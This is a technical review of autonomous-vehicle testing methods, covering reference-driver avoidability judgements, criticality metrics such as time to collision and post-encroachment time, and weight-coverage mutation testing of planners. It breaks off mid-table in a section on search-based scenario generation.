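### What would a careful driver have done?

A safe path may require reactions that no person has. UN Regulation 157, which covers the approval of automated lane keeping systems, instead sets the standard of a careful and competent human driver. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) turns this standard into a test, attributing a crash to the system if a model of such a driver would have avoided it in the same encounter.

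One driver model comes from the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association. Tran and colleagues describe its driver as careful and highly skilled. After perceiving a danger, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge it and another 0.75 seconds to get a foot on the brake, which is in line with the figure Japanese police and courts use. Deceleration then rises to 7.6 m/s² over 0.6 seconds. At 20 km/h, this driver needs about 10 metres to stop and covers almost two thirds of that before the brakes come on.

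Tran and colleagues use this driver to build benchmarks for two situations, in which an oncoming car either makes a U-turn or swerves out of its lane around an obstacle. They simulate the reference driver at many speeds and distances and mark each scenario as avoidable or unavoidable. The boundary is sharp. In one set of U-turns, with the ego vehicle at 20 km/h and the other car at 10 km/h, the reference driver crashes if the U-turn begins 15 metres away but not 16 metres away.

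The reference driver only brakes, so "unavoidable" means that this driver's braking would not have prevented the crash. Steering might still have prevented it. Tran and colleagues accept this limitation because they want a minimum standard, in which an automated system should avoid any crash that a driver who only brakes can avoid.

They then tested Autoware and six end-to-end autopilots on scenarios just on the avoidable side of the boundary. The systems crashed in 176 of 426 runs. Each scenario also had at least one run without a crash, which is good evidence that the "avoidable" labels were right.

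The Autoware crashes support the criticism of using planner settings to define whether a crash was avoidable. In one U-turn, 1.7 seconds before impact, Autoware predicted that the other car would drive diagonally across several lanes and off the road. It did not correct this prediction until a second later. Changing the planner's cost weights would not have corrected it. But adding an emergency brake outside the planner prevented all of Autoware's U-turn crashes and left only three crashes in the swerve tests.

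A second model, the Fuzzy Safety Model, grades its braking by how dangerous the situation is. Xiao and colleagues give the values they take from Regulation 157, including a reaction time of 0.75 seconds, comfortable braking of 4 m/s² and maximum braking of 6 m/s². The model calculates a distance at which the driver has no need to brake and a shorter one at which the situation is unsafe, assuming that the car ahead could brake at 7 m/s². With v for the ego vehicle's speed and u for the other car's, these are

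safe distance = 0.75v + v²/(2 × 4) − u²/(2 × 7) + 2

unsafe distance = 0.75v + v²/(2 × 6) − u²/(2 × 7)

Suppose a car travelling at 15 m/s cuts in 42 metres ahead of an ego vehicle travelling at 20 m/s. The safe distance is 50.9 metres and the unsafe distance is 32.3 metres. The model subtracts a standstill distance of 2 metres from the actual distance, leaving 40 metres. That is 59% of the way from the safe distance to the unsafe distance, so the driver brakes at 59% of the comfortable rate, or 2.3 m/s². If a second calculation shows that a crash is imminent, braking rises to between 4 and 6 m/s².

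### When reference drivers disagree

Xiao and colleagues built CARS, a system that trains another car to cause crashes that the ego vehicle should have avoided. It produced 408 crashes in city traffic. For each one, they replayed the other car's path exactly and let a reference driver control the ego vehicle's speed along its original path. They used three reference drivers, which were the fuzzy model, the Japanese model, and one based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal safe-distance rules.

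The fuzzy driver avoided 88.7% of the crashes, the Japanese driver 79.7% and the RSS driver 97.1%. All three avoided the same 73.8% (about 301 crashes) and failed on another 2.2% (about nine). For the remaining 98 or so, nearly a quarter of the total, whether the crash counts as avoidable depends on the driver model.

No reference driver was consistently the most lenient. Xiao and colleagues applied the same drivers to crashes from two earlier generators, STRIVE and SafeSim, and from Bezier-CAT, a rule-based method that steers a car to intercept the ego vehicle.

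| Source of the crashes | Avoidable for the fuzzy driver | Avoidable for the Japanese driver | Avoidable for the RSS driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARS | 88.7% | 79.7% | 97.1% |
| SafeSim | 44.8% | 44.8% | 44.8% |
| Bezier-CAT | 21.1% | 36.4% | 15.0% |
| STRIVE | 7.3% | 5.8% | 6.1% |

The Japanese driver avoided the fewest CARS crashes but the most Bezier-CAT crashes, so a tester can't correct for the choice of reference driver by adding or subtracting a few percentage points.

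Xiao and colleagues argue that 88.7% is a lower bound on the share of CARS crashes that were avoidable. Any crash the fuzzy driver avoids by braking was avoidable, and steering might have prevented some of the others. By the same argument, the 97.8% that at least one reference driver avoided is a better lower bound. But it is a bound on how many crashes were physically avoidable, not on how many a careful driver would have avoided.

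The argument also depends on keeping the other car's path fixed in the replay, but CARS trained that car to close in on the ego vehicle, and it might have reacted if the ego vehicle had braked earlier. Nishiyama and colleagues avoid this problem by rerunning the other drivers, though the encounter then differs slightly each time.

Driver models that only brake are a poorer standard where steering matters. In roundabouts, the fuzzy driver avoided only 57.5% of the CARS crashes. Xiao and colleagues attribute this partly to the curved approaches, which leave a braking driver fewer ways to avoid a crash. Their tests also involve only vehicles, and including pedestrians and cyclists would require different assumptions about how they move and who is responsible.

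Developers face the same problem when they test emergencies. In *Collision avoidance testing of the Waymo automated driving system*, Kusano, Beatty and colleagues describe tests in which another road user starts a conflict that requires urgent evasive action, so testers can learn little about the ego vehicle from a crash alone.

### Blame from the point of impact

Benchmarks with thousands of runs often assign blame with a rule based on the geometry of the crash, which takes less work. The planner benchmark nuPlan, for example, has a category for at-fault crashes. Under a typical rule, the ego vehicle is at fault if it drives its front into a stationary car, but not if it is standing still when another car hits it.

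A rule like this needs no replay and no model of a driver, and it always gives the same result for the same crash. But the point of impact is weak evidence of what either driver could have done. If the ego vehicle brakes hard for no reason and the car behind runs into it, a tester using the rule may clear a planner that could have prevented the crash by not braking. If a car cuts in and stops 5 metres ahead, and the front of the ego vehicle hits it, the tester may blame a planner that had no time to react.

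Judging fault affects a benchmark's results only if the benchmark scores at-fault and blameless crashes differently. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026), an at-fault crash reduces the score for a run to zero. But any crash with another road user ends the run, and a run that ends before the ego vehicle reaches its goal also scores zero. By this description, the planner scores zero for a crash with another road user whether or not it caused the crash.

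Some researchers have used large language models to help assign responsibility, which allows for more context than a geometric rule. Li and colleagues warn that the models' answers can differ from human judgement, so the tester would also need a way to check them.

### One crash, several verdicts

The example of the car that halts across the lane also shows how much the alternative matters. The table gives the distance the ego vehicle needs to stop from 72 km/h, measured from the moment the danger becomes apparent.

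| Alternative | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| Braking at once at 8 m/s² | 25 m |
| The stopping distance in *Teach-to-Crash* | 32 m |
| The fuzzy model's reaction time and maximum braking | 53 m |
| The Japanese careful driver | 55 m |

If the car halts 15 metres ahead, neither a vehicle that brakes at once nor either of the human driver models can avoid the crash. At 60 metres, they all can. At 40 metres, the vehicle that brakes at once can avoid it, but the human driver models can't.

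Both verdicts are right, but they are based on different standards. An automated vehicle may be able to react faster than a person, so a developer looking for faults has good reason to use the physical limit. A regulator who wants to know whether the vehicle drives at least as well as a careful person needs to use the reference driver. Calling a crash "avoidable" tells neither of them much, so a test report should also state the alternative, when it takes over, and whether the other road users can respond.

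Even a well-chosen alternative does not help with bad driving that ends without a crash. In many of the near misses that Nishiyama and colleagues simulated, the ego vehicle was already yielding to a car that turned without slowing down. They chose not to apply their avoidability check to near misses, because a planner that is already driving safely does not always need to avoid them.

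## What do minimum distance and other driving metrics measure?

Driving metrics are numbers computed from a path. They can distinguish a near miss from a drive on an empty road, which a crash check cannot do. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr et al., 2021) compares 43 measures of how dangerous a traffic situation is, including the crash check, which has a value of 0 or 1. Each metric covers only part of what makes driving good or bad, so two metrics can rank the same pair of runs in opposite orders.

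### Minimum distance

Laurent and colleagues define the minimum distance of a run as the smallest straight-line distance between the ego vehicle and any other object at any timestep:

minimum distance = the smallest value, over all i and j, of √((xₑ(i) − xⱼ(i))² + (yₑ(i) − yⱼ(i))²)

Here xₑ(i) and yₑ(i) are the coordinates of the ego vehicle at timestep i, and xⱼ(i) and yⱼ(i) are those of object j. The calculation needs only recorded positions, not predictions of what anyone will do next, and it gives a value for every run with at least one other object.

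The formula treats each vehicle as a single point, which matters at short range. Suppose every car is 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide. If the ego vehicle stops with its centre 4.6 metres behind the centre of the car in front, the gap between the cars is 10 centimetres. If it passes an oncoming car with 3.5 metres between their centres, the gap is 1.7 metres. The pass looks more dangerous when measured between centres, even though its gap is much larger. *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* (Cho, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by measuring between the outlines of the vehicles.

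The closest approach can also fall between two timesteps. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s and passes a post at a true distance of 1 metre. If its position is recorded every 0.1 seconds, it travels 2 metres between recordings, and the recorded minimum is at most 1.4 metres. If its position is recorded every 0.5 seconds, it travels 10 metres between recordings, and the recorded minimum could be as high as 5.1 metres.

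A subtler problem is that minimum distance reflects only one moment of the run. Suppose the ego vehicle stops 1.5 metres behind a car at a red light, and later passes a cyclist at 60 km/h, leaving a gap of 1.6 metres. The minimum distance for the run is 1.5 metres, from the harmless stop. If an update to the planner doubles the gap to the cyclist, the minimum distance doesn't change.

A tester could instead use the mean, the median or a sum over time. But a long stretch of empty road reduces the effect of a near miss on the mean. Westhofen and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet say which is best in general, and call for experiments to compare them.

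### Time to collision

Minimum distance also ignores speed. Time to collision (TTC), which dates from 1972, is the time until two road users would collide if both kept their present motion. For one car following another, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AuthSim*, give the usual formula:

TTC = gap / (speed of the car behind − speed of the car in front)

If the gap is 20 metres and the car behind is 10 m/s faster, the time to collision (TTC) is 2 seconds. TTC has a value at every moment, and testers often keep the lowest one in a run. *AgentDrive* (2026), a benchmark with driving scenarios generated by a language model, uses this lowest value.

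TTC detects a fast approach while the gap is still large, but it is infinite whenever the gap is constant or growing. An ego vehicle following 5 metres behind a lorry at 25 m/s has an infinite TTC as long as the lorry keeps the same speed, although it would probably hit the lorry if the lorry braked hard. A simpler metric, time headway, detects this risk. It is the gap divided by the ego vehicle's speed, here 0.2 seconds. According to Westhofen and colleagues, regulators in several countries use time headway for recommendations and as a threshold for fines.

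When two speeds are nearly equal, small errors in them change the TTC a great deal. With a gap of 20 metres and a speed difference of 2 m/s, the TTC is 10 seconds. If the true difference is 1 m/s larger or smaller, the true TTC is 6.7 or 20 seconds. This matters for data from real roads, but hardly at all in a simulator, where the speeds are exact. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (Salah, Li and Wang, 2026) cites an earlier review which found that most research on near-miss metrics ignores errors in the recorded paths.

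TTC works worst where vehicles' paths cross. A simple prediction treats each vehicle as a point that keeps its present speed and direction. Two such points collide only if they reach the same spot at exactly the same time, so the TTC is almost always infinite, even when the vehicles narrowly miss each other. A slight change of direction can also make the TTC jump from two seconds to infinity, though the danger barely changes. Using the vehicles' outlines in the prediction helps, and Salah and colleagues recommend a two-dimensional version of TTC for crossing traffic.

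Pedestrians are harder still, because they can stop or turn at any moment. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues, 2026) tested how well several metrics identify the road users a vehicle must notice to stay out of danger, using 480 simulated scenarios from a dataset built around accidents. Of the pedestrians TTC marked as critical, 99% were labeled critical, but TTC marked only 3% of all the pedestrians with that label.

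A related metric, time to accident, found 97% of the critical pedestrians, but only 9% of those it marked were critical. The labels may explain part of TTC's poor result, because one of the two labelling methods assumes that a pedestrian could walk off in any direction. Even so, a tester who relies on TTC alone will miss many critical pedestrians.

### Post-encroachment time

For crossing paths, testers often use post-encroachment time (PET). It is the time between one road user leaving the area where the paths cross and the other entering it:

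PET = time the second road user enters − time the first road user leaves

PET reveals the near miss in the careless merge described earlier, where the vehicles started 100 and 111 metres from the merge point at 20 m/s. The critical zone extends 5 metres either side of that point. The ego vehicle left the zone after 105/20 = 5.25 seconds and the other vehicle entered it after 106/20 = 5.30 seconds, so the PET is 0.05 seconds. A TTC based on points would have been infinite throughout.

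A tester can compute PET only after both road users have passed, so it is useful for judging a finished run but comes too late for a vehicle that has to react. Predicted versions exist, but they again depend on assumptions about how everyone will move. PET also ignores speed, although a one-second gap between two cars is much less serious in a car park than at 80 km/h.

PET can also miss danger that another road user averted. If the ego vehicle pulls out in front of a cyclist, who brakes hard and waits, the cyclist enters the area several seconds later. The PET is then long, as it would be after a courteous manoeuvre. The tester could detect the problem from the cyclist's braking, but only by measuring other road users as well as the ego vehicle.

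### Required braking and comfort

The same TTC can call for very different responses. If the ego vehicle is 2 metres behind another car and closing at 1 m/s, the TTC is 2 seconds. It is also 2 seconds at a gap of 40 metres and a closing speed of 20 m/s. The deceleration rate to avoid a crash (DRAC) separates these cases. It is the steady braking that would just prevent a collision if the car in front kept its speed:

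DRAC = (closing speed)² / (2 × gap) = closing speed / (2 × TTC)

The DRAC is 0.25 m/s² in the first case, which is hardly noticeable, and 5 m/s² in the second, which is severe. Like TTC, it does not detect tailgating at equal speeds, and it leaves out reaction time. The simple formula also underestimates the danger if the car in front is braking.

A required deceleration also means little unless the tester knows how hard the vehicle can brake. In *VLM-CASE*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) note that tyres can lose half their grip or more on snow-covered asphalt compared with dry asphalt. The brake threat number accounts for this by dividing the required deceleration by the available deceleration. If the result is 1 or more, braking alone cannot prevent the collision. Testers can use a separate steer threat number to assess whether steering could.

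DRAC measures the braking that a situation demands, whereas comfort metrics measure what the passengers feel. Laurent and colleagues use the largest acceleration in either direction:

comfort value = the largest |a(i)| over all timesteps i

A higher value means a less comfortable ride. The metric reflects harsh braking and harsh acceleration, but one hard stop counts the same as twenty. If a(i) is only the rate at which speed changes, the metric also doesn't reflect sharp cornering. A car that takes a bend with a radius of 50 metres at a steady 15 m/s has a sideways acceleration of 15²/50 = 4.5 m/s², but its speed doesn't change. Laurent and colleagues mention maximum sideways acceleration as an alternative.

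Jerk captures how abrupt a manoeuvre is:

jerk = change in acceleration / time between measurements

Westhofen and colleagues note that jerk is used for buses and trains, where standing passengers have to keep their balance. The calculated value depends heavily on the interval between measurements. *Learning the Pareto Space of Multi-Objective Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses an interval of 0.1 seconds. If a vehicle goes from no braking to braking at 8 m/s² between two measurements, its calculated jerk is 80 m/s³ with a 0.1-second interval, but only 16 m/s³ with a half-second interval. Jerk values from two studies can therefore be compared only if both use the same interval and similar smoothing.

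Comfort metrics have a more basic limitation as a test oracle. A planner that brakes as hard as it can for a child who runs into the road gets a very poor comfort value even though it did the right thing. Hard braking may also be the correct response to a planner's own earlier mistake, and the comfort value does not distinguish between these cases.

### Two planners approach a slower car

An invented example shows how these metrics can rank two planners differently. The ego vehicle drives at 20 m/s and comes up behind a car travelling at a steady 10 m/s. Planner A starts braking when the gap is 56 metres and slows at 1 m/s². Planner B starts braking when the gap is 14.25 metres and slows at 8 m/s². Both stop braking at 10 m/s and then follow the car at a constant distance.

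Let u be the closing speed, which starts at 10 m/s and falls to zero, and let b be the braking rate. At any moment while the planner brakes, the gap equals the final gap plus u²/(2b). Dividing by u gives

TTC = final gap / u + u / (2b)

Planner A ends 6 metres behind the other car, so its TTC while braking is 6/u + u/2, where u is the closing speed in m/s. This TTC is lowest, at about 3.5 seconds, when the closing speed has fallen to 3.5 m/s. Planner B ends 8 metres behind, so its TTC while braking is 8/u + u/16. This TTC is lowest, at about 1.4 seconds, when Planner B starts to brake.

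| Metric | Planner A | Planner B | Better value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum distance | 6 m | 8 m | B |
| Shortest time headway | 0.58 s | 0.64 s | B |
| Lowest TTC | 3.5 s | 1.4 s | A |
| Highest DRAC | 0.9 m/s² | 3.5 m/s² | A |
| Largest acceleration | 1 m/s² | 8 m/s² | A |

Most passengers would choose planner A. Planner B scores better on minimum distance because the minimum occurs at the end of the manoeuvre, when both vehicles are travelling at the same speed and the danger has passed. The metric does not reflect how late B braked. On a snowy road, where the ego vehicle might brake at only 3 m/s², planner B would hit the other car at a closing speed of about 14 km/h, while planner A would still avoid a collision.

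The minimum distance is still somewhat useful here. A gap of 6 metres at 10 m/s is a headway of 0.6 seconds, which is too short if planner A maintains it. Planner A brakes well but then follows too closely. TTC doesn't reflect the close following, because it is infinite once the speeds match.

*CORTEX-AVD* (Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025), a system that searches for dangerous scenarios, treats a smaller minimum distance as a sign of higher risk. It also records the distance and the TTC when the vehicles are approaching each other fastest. In this example, the closing speed stays at its highest until braking starts, at a gap of 56 metres for planner A and 14.25 metres for planner B. The extra distance measurement would therefore show that planner B brakes late.

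Another option is to measure how long the danger lasts. Time-exposed TTC is the total time that the TTC is at or below a chosen limit. With a limit of 2 seconds, the result is 0 seconds for planner A and 1.2 seconds for planner B. With a limit of 4 seconds, it is 4.0 seconds for A and 3.6 seconds for B, so planner B now looks slightly better. Planner A is in mild danger for longer because it brakes gently.

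Time-integrated TTC corrects for this by also counting how far the TTC falls below the limit. With a limit of 4 seconds, it is 1.4 s² for planner A and 5.3 s² for planner B, which restores the sensible ranking of A as safer than B. Westhofen and colleagues consider it the more accurate of the two metrics.

### Lane position and progress

The metrics described so far would not detect a planner that drives on the wrong side of an empty road or never moves, so testers also measure lane position and progress. Cho and colleagues use several such measures in AlpaSim, an open-source NVIDIA simulator for closed-loop driving tests.

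A run counts as off-road if the ego vehicle's outline touches a road edge while part of the vehicle is outside the lane area. It counts as "wrong lane" if the vehicle's centre is in a lane whose direction differs from the vehicle's heading by more than 120 degrees. The wrong-lane check catches driving against traffic, but not a vehicle that straddles two lanes going the same way or drives straight on from a turn-only lane.

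A third measure compares the ego vehicle's path with the one in a recording:

largest deviation = the largest distance from the ego vehicle's centre to the nearest point of the recorded path

Deviation from the recorded route detects drifting and wrong turns. It is measured to the nearest point on the route, regardless of when the recorded vehicle was there, so a planner that follows the route exactly at twice the recorded speed has a deviation of zero. Deviation can also be large when leaving the route is sensible, such as when the planner steers around a van that wasn't parked there during the recording.

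For progress, Cho and colleagues find the point on the recorded path that corresponds to the ego vehicle's final position:

progress = distance along the recorded path to that point / total length of the path

If the path is 200 metres long and the vehicle reaches the 150-metre point, its progress is 0.75. A planner that stands still scores near zero, so the metric penalises passivity that a crash check rewards. But a vehicle that waits for a school bus also loses progress, and one that speeds or runs a red light may gain some. In the example above, planners A and B have nearly the same progress because they finish 2 metres apart behind the same car.

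### When more distance is not better

Some metrics have a clear preferred direction, so that, all else being equal, a lower DRAC is better and so is a lower rate of driving off the road. A larger minimum distance is not always better, because a planner can increase it by driving worse. It could fail to set off, stop in the middle of the road, or move into the oncoming lane to keep clear of parked cars. Cho and colleagues therefore treat minimum obstacle distance as a diagnostic with no preferred direction.

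Their results support this choice. They ran each of eight driving models once through 913 scenes. The table lists the models from widest to narrowest average clearance. GroundAct is the researchers' own model.

| Model | Minimum distance | Progress | Scenes with an at-fault crash | Scenes with wrong-lane driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-R1 | 4.65 m | 0.68 | 15.6% | 29.5% |
| FSDrive | 4.45 m | 0.60 | 19.3% | 21.0% |
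| Alpamayo 1.5 | 4.41 m | 0.68 | 16.6% | 29.7% |
| AutoVLA | 3.99 m | 0.71 | 11.8% | 21.1% |
| LCDrive | 3.87 m | 0.64 | 25.9% | 18.9% |
| SpanVLA | 3.79 m | 0.70 | 15.6% | 20.7% |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | 3.72 m | 0.71 | 8.4% | 22.0% |
| GroundAct | 3.64 m | 0.75 | 10.5% | 20.7% |

The two models with the smallest clearance had the fewest at-fault crashes and made the most progress. Two of the three models with the widest clearance drove against traffic most often. A tester who ranked the models by minimum distance would put GroundAct last, although it did well on every other measure in the table.

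Part of this pattern may come from how the simulator measures. It stops measuring at the first crash, the first departure from the road, or the first deviation of 4 metres from the recorded path. A model that fails early passes fewer objects, such as parked cars, than a better model that completes the route, so its minimum distance tends to be larger.

How much distance is enough also depends on the situation. A metre is plenty when two cars pass in a car park but far too little when a car overtakes a cyclist at 80 km/h. *Learning the Pareto Space of Multi-Objective Autonomous Driving* uses a metric meant to account for this. A model learns the distribution of spacing that road users normally keep in a given context, and the metric scores the actual spacing against it. However, the model's average error was 6.4 metres, more than the whole gap planner A leaves. Normal spacing may also be unsafe,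 since plenty of drivers follow too closely.

### How to choose a metric for a scenario

The type of conflict is a good starting point for choosing a metric. Salah and colleagues reviewed 56 sources and found no near-miss metric that is valid everywhere. They recommend ordinary time to collision (TTC), or a version that accounts for acceleration, when one vehicle follows another. They recommend two-dimensional TTC or post-encroachment time (PET) for crossing paths, and PET for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists.

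Westhofen and colleagues propose a more systematic method with five steps:

1. List what the task requires of a metric, such as the kinds of road user and scenario it must cover.
2. Rank these requirements by importance.
3. Assess every available metric against them.
4. Take the most important requirement and discard every metric that fails it.
5. Repeat with the next requirement until none remain. If no metric survives, relax the requirements or look for more metrics.

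They demonstrate the method on a left turn across oncoming traffic, with the aim of finding dangerous versions of the scenario for later tests. They start with 43 metrics and keep 14, including PET and required acceleration. They reject TTC and the metrics built on it because a simple prediction often shows no collision during a turn. They also reject the predicted closest distance between the two vehicles because it does not sufficiently reflect the turning vehicle's state, such as its speed.

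The method makes the reasons for a choice explicit, so another tester can dispute them. But the assessments rest largely on the researchers' judgement, and they say that evidence is missing for many metrics. Some of the results are also debatable. For example, the method keeps jerk as a metric, although the formula for jerk does not involve the oncoming car. If a planner turns smoothly into that car's path, jerk stays low until one of the cars brakes.

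How accurate a metric must be also depends on the purpose of the test. Westhofen and colleagues describe the accuracy of a metric with a chosen limit by two rates. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous situations that it marks as dangerous, and specificity is the share of harmless situations that it marks as harmless. Low sensitivity leads to false acceptances, and low specificity leads to false rejections. An engineer filtering thousands of hours of recordings for near misses can accept low specificity, because later checks will remove the false alarms. Someone who uses a single metric to decide whether to block a planner's release needs both rates to be high.

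For junctions in cities, Westhofen and colleagues advise against relying on time to collision (TTC) alone and recommend using several metrics together. Each metric should detect dangers that the others miss. Adding the deceleration rate to avoid a crash (DRAC) helps because, at the same TTC, DRAC is higher when the cars are closing faster. Neither metric detects a tailgater who matches the speed of the car in front, but time headway would.

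### Do near misses predict crashes?

Low TTC and hard braking matter mainly because they are supposed to indicate crash risk. Some of the best evidence that they do comes from human drivers. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) compared hard braking with police-reported crashes on about 100,000 road segments in California and 65,500 in Virginia, using braking data from vehicles running Google's Android Auto. Hard braking occurred on 18 times as many segments as reported crashes did, which is the main reason to use such data.

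Road segments with more hard braking per mile also had more crashes per mile, even after the researchers adjusted for road type, ramps and the number of lanes. One freeway segment near San Francisco, where traffic joins and leaves within about 100 metres, had more than 80 crashes in ten years. Its rate of hard braking was over 70 times the average for California freeways.

The link was much stronger in Virginia than in California. In the study's statistical model, the coefficient for hard braking was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. If the model uses natural logarithms, a segment with twice as much hard braking would have a crash rate about 17% higher in Virginia but only 1.4% higher in California. A tester could not use one state's figure to predict crashes in the other. The braking data cover September 2025 and the crash data cover about ten years, so the comparison can only pick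 up causes that stay the same for years, such as the layout of a junction.

The study has another limitation for testing planners. It shows that dangerous places have more hard braking, but not that a driver or planner that brakes hard more often will crash more often in the same place. An automated vehicle that brakes hard and early for every ambiguous shadow might have many hard-braking events and few frontal crashes, though it might be hit from behind more often.

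The evidence for TTC as a measure of absolute risk is weaker still. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) argues that values between 1.0 and 2.5 seconds are ambiguous, because many encounters with a TTC below 1.5 seconds end safely. Very low values are agreed to be dangerous, but there is no agreement on where danger begins. *AgentDrive*, for example, classifies a run as unsafe if the TTC falls below 0.5 seconds and as a near miss if it falls below 1.0 second, so even planner B's late braking would count as safe. *Simulating the Unseen* concludes that near-miss metrics can reliably rank situations by severity, but cannot reliably estimate how often crashes will happen.

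Extreme value theory may make it possible to estimate crash rates from near misses. Researchers fit a statistical curve to the most severe near misses, such as those with the shortest PETs, and extend it to the point where a near miss becomes a crash, which for PET is zero. Salah and colleagues describe recent work that uses this method to estimate short-term crash risk from data collected by automated vehicles. The method needs no crash data, which is useful because crashes are rare. But as *Simulating the Unseen* points out, it depends on strong assumptions about the shape of the curve where there is little or no data, and these are hard to verify.

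The relationship between near misses and crashes in human driving may also not hold for automated vehicles. A human driver with a TTC of 1.4 seconds may spend half of it reacting, whereas an automated vehicle may start braking much sooner. Westhofen and colleagues note that a suitable limit for TTC can depend on whether a person or a machine is driving. The same number of near misses could therefore mean fewer crashes for an automated vehicle than for a person. It could also mean more crashes, if the near misses come from a fault that will eventually occur where there is too little room to avoid a collision.

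## How are metrics used to compare paths and to search for bad driving?

A tester can use a metric to compare two paths through the same scenario without knowing what a good value would be. Laurent and colleagues (2019) compare paths this way to check whether a set of test scenarios exercises every part of a planner's cost function. Other researchers use metrics to steer an automated search towards dangerous scenarios. Both uses depend on a simulator that gives nearly the same result each time it runs the same test, and some popular simulators don't.

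### Six weights and 42 altered planners

The industrial planner in the 2019 study has six cost weights. The first, w₁, multiplies the largest sideways acceleration along a candidate path. The other five are fixed penalties that apply only if the path exceeds a limit on sideways acceleration (w₂), speed (w₃), acceleration (w₄), braking (w₅) or curvature (w₆).

A test suite can include many traffic situations and still never bring one of these weights into play, like the speeding penalty in the earlier cyclist example. Laurent and colleagues therefore say that a scenario covers a weight if some other value of that weight would make the planner drive differently. They can't try every value, so they try seven:

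1. Run the original planner in a scenario and record its path.
2. Multiply one weight by 0, 0.5, 0.9, 1.1, 1.5, 2 or 10, and leave the other five alone.
3. Run this altered planner, called a mutant, in the same scenario.
4. Compare the two paths. If they differ by more than a threshold, the scenario covers the weight.

Applying each of seven multipliers to each of six weights gives 42 mutants. These changes only disturb the planner's choices, whereas the changes in ordinary mutation testing imitate programmers' mistakes.

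In the same example, a planner with a gap weight of 3 slows down and then passes, leaving 1.1 metres. Multiplying the weight by 0.9 or 1.1 changes nothing. Multiplying it by 0 or 0.5 makes the planner pass immediately, leaving half a metre, and multiplying it by 1.5, 2 or 10 makes it stay behind. Five of the seven mutants drive differently, so the scenario covers the gap weight.

### Three rules for comparing two paths

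Laurent and colleagues compare paths with three rules. In the formulas, a prime (′) marks the mutant's path, and each θ is a threshold that an expert has to set.

- Position rule: √((x(i) − x′(i))² + (y(i) − y′(i))²) > θ_P at any timestep i
- Minimum distance rule: |minimum distance − minimum distance′| > θ_S
- Acceleration rule: |largest |a(i)| − largest |a′(i)|| > θ_C

The position rule is the easiest to satisfy. A planner's minimum distance to other objects can't change by more than its position does, so if both rules use the same threshold, the minimum distance rule never detects a mutant that the position rule misses.

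Acceleration is not tied to position in this way. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² for a tenth of a second, then regains its speed at 2 m/s², ends up only 12 centimetres behind where it would have been without braking. With a position threshold of half a metre, only the acceleration rule could detect that jolt. In the experiments, however, all three thresholds were 0, so any difference counted.

### How the choice of rule changes the result

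The test suite had ten scenarios. In most of them, the ego vehicle had to deal with one or two other road users, for example by overtaking a parked car or giving way at a crossing. The researchers designed nine scenarios by hand. They found the tenth, in which two objects cross closely in front of the ego vehicle, by searching for dangerous situations. The table shows how many scenarios covered each weight.

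| Weight | Position rule | Minimum distance rule | Acceleration rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ (sideways acceleration, multiplied) | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| w₂ (sideways acceleration over limit) | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| w₃ (speed over limit) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| w₄ (acceleration over limit) | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| w₅ (braking over limit) | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| w₆ (curvature over limit) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The suite covers all six weights under the position rule, so a tester using that rule could stop adding scenarios, but it misses two weights under either the minimum distance rule or the acceleration rule. The position rule detected 21 of the 42 mutants in at least one scenario, the minimum distance rule detected 16, and the acceleration rule detected 7.

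Small changes to the weights mostly had no effect. Under the position rule, multiplying a weight by 0.9 changed a path only for w₄, and multiplying by 1.1 did so only for w₅. A 10% error in any of the other four weights would therefore not have changed the driving in any of the ten scenarios.

A weight that no scenario covers may need a better scenario, or it may never affect the planner, which would point to a design fault. No general procedure can distinguish these cases. A scenario that covers no weight is easier to deal with. In one such scenario, the ego vehicle drives straight on while an oncoming car stays in its own lane. None of the 42 mutants changed the path, and Laurent and colleagues suggest dropping the scenario.

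### Different does not mean better

All three rules use absolute differences, so they give the same result whether the mutant drives better or worse than the original. In the cyclist example, the minimum distance rule detects both the worse mutants, which cut the gap to half a metre, and the better ones, which never crowd the cyclist.

The same thing happened in one of the study's scenarios, where the ego vehicle has to turn across the path of an oncoming car. Some mutants accelerated harder to get across first, and others accelerated more gently and let the car pass. The acceleration rule detected the change in both cases.

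The researchers sometimes call a mutant's path safer on thin evidence. When they removed the speeding penalty (w₃), the planner got away from the two crossing objects sooner by giving less weight to the speed limit, but its minimum distance stayed the same. For w₆, they write that relaxing the limit on sharp turns let the planner find a safer path. But in their results, only the mutant with ten times the penalty changed the path, and that mutant makes the limit stricter.

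Weight coverage therefore measures the tests, not the planner. In 2019 it was still unknown whether test suites that cover more weights also find more faults, and the researchers left that question for later work.

In *Achieving Weight Coverage for an Autonomous Driving System with Search-based Test Generation*, Laurent, Arcaini and colleagues (2020) automated the part previously done by hand, using a search to generate scenarios that cover the weights. In *Parameter Coverage for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems under Uncertainty*, Laurent, Klikovits and colleagues (2023) extended the idea from cost weights to other parameters, such as the thresholds in a system's decision rules. They tested it on a different driving system, Autonomoose, and found that the criterion still distinguishes between scenarios. They also stopped assuming that one run per planner is enough, because simulators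 vary slightly from run to run.

### A falling distance as a guide

Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of the ego vehicle in three simulated runs, and the vehicle avoids the pedestrian each time, with minimum distances of 6.0, 3.2 and 1.4 metres. All three runs pass a crash check, but a search guided by minimum distance keeps the third, makes the pedestrian start a little later or walk a little faster, and runs the simulation again. If the distance falls to 0.9 metres, the change has brought the scenario closer to a failure.

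Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, keep the guide and the verdict separate. The guide is a fitness function, a continuous number such as minimum distance that shows how close a run came to a failure. The verdict comes from a test oracle with fixed thresholds:

| Scenario | System under test | A run fails if |
|---|---|---|
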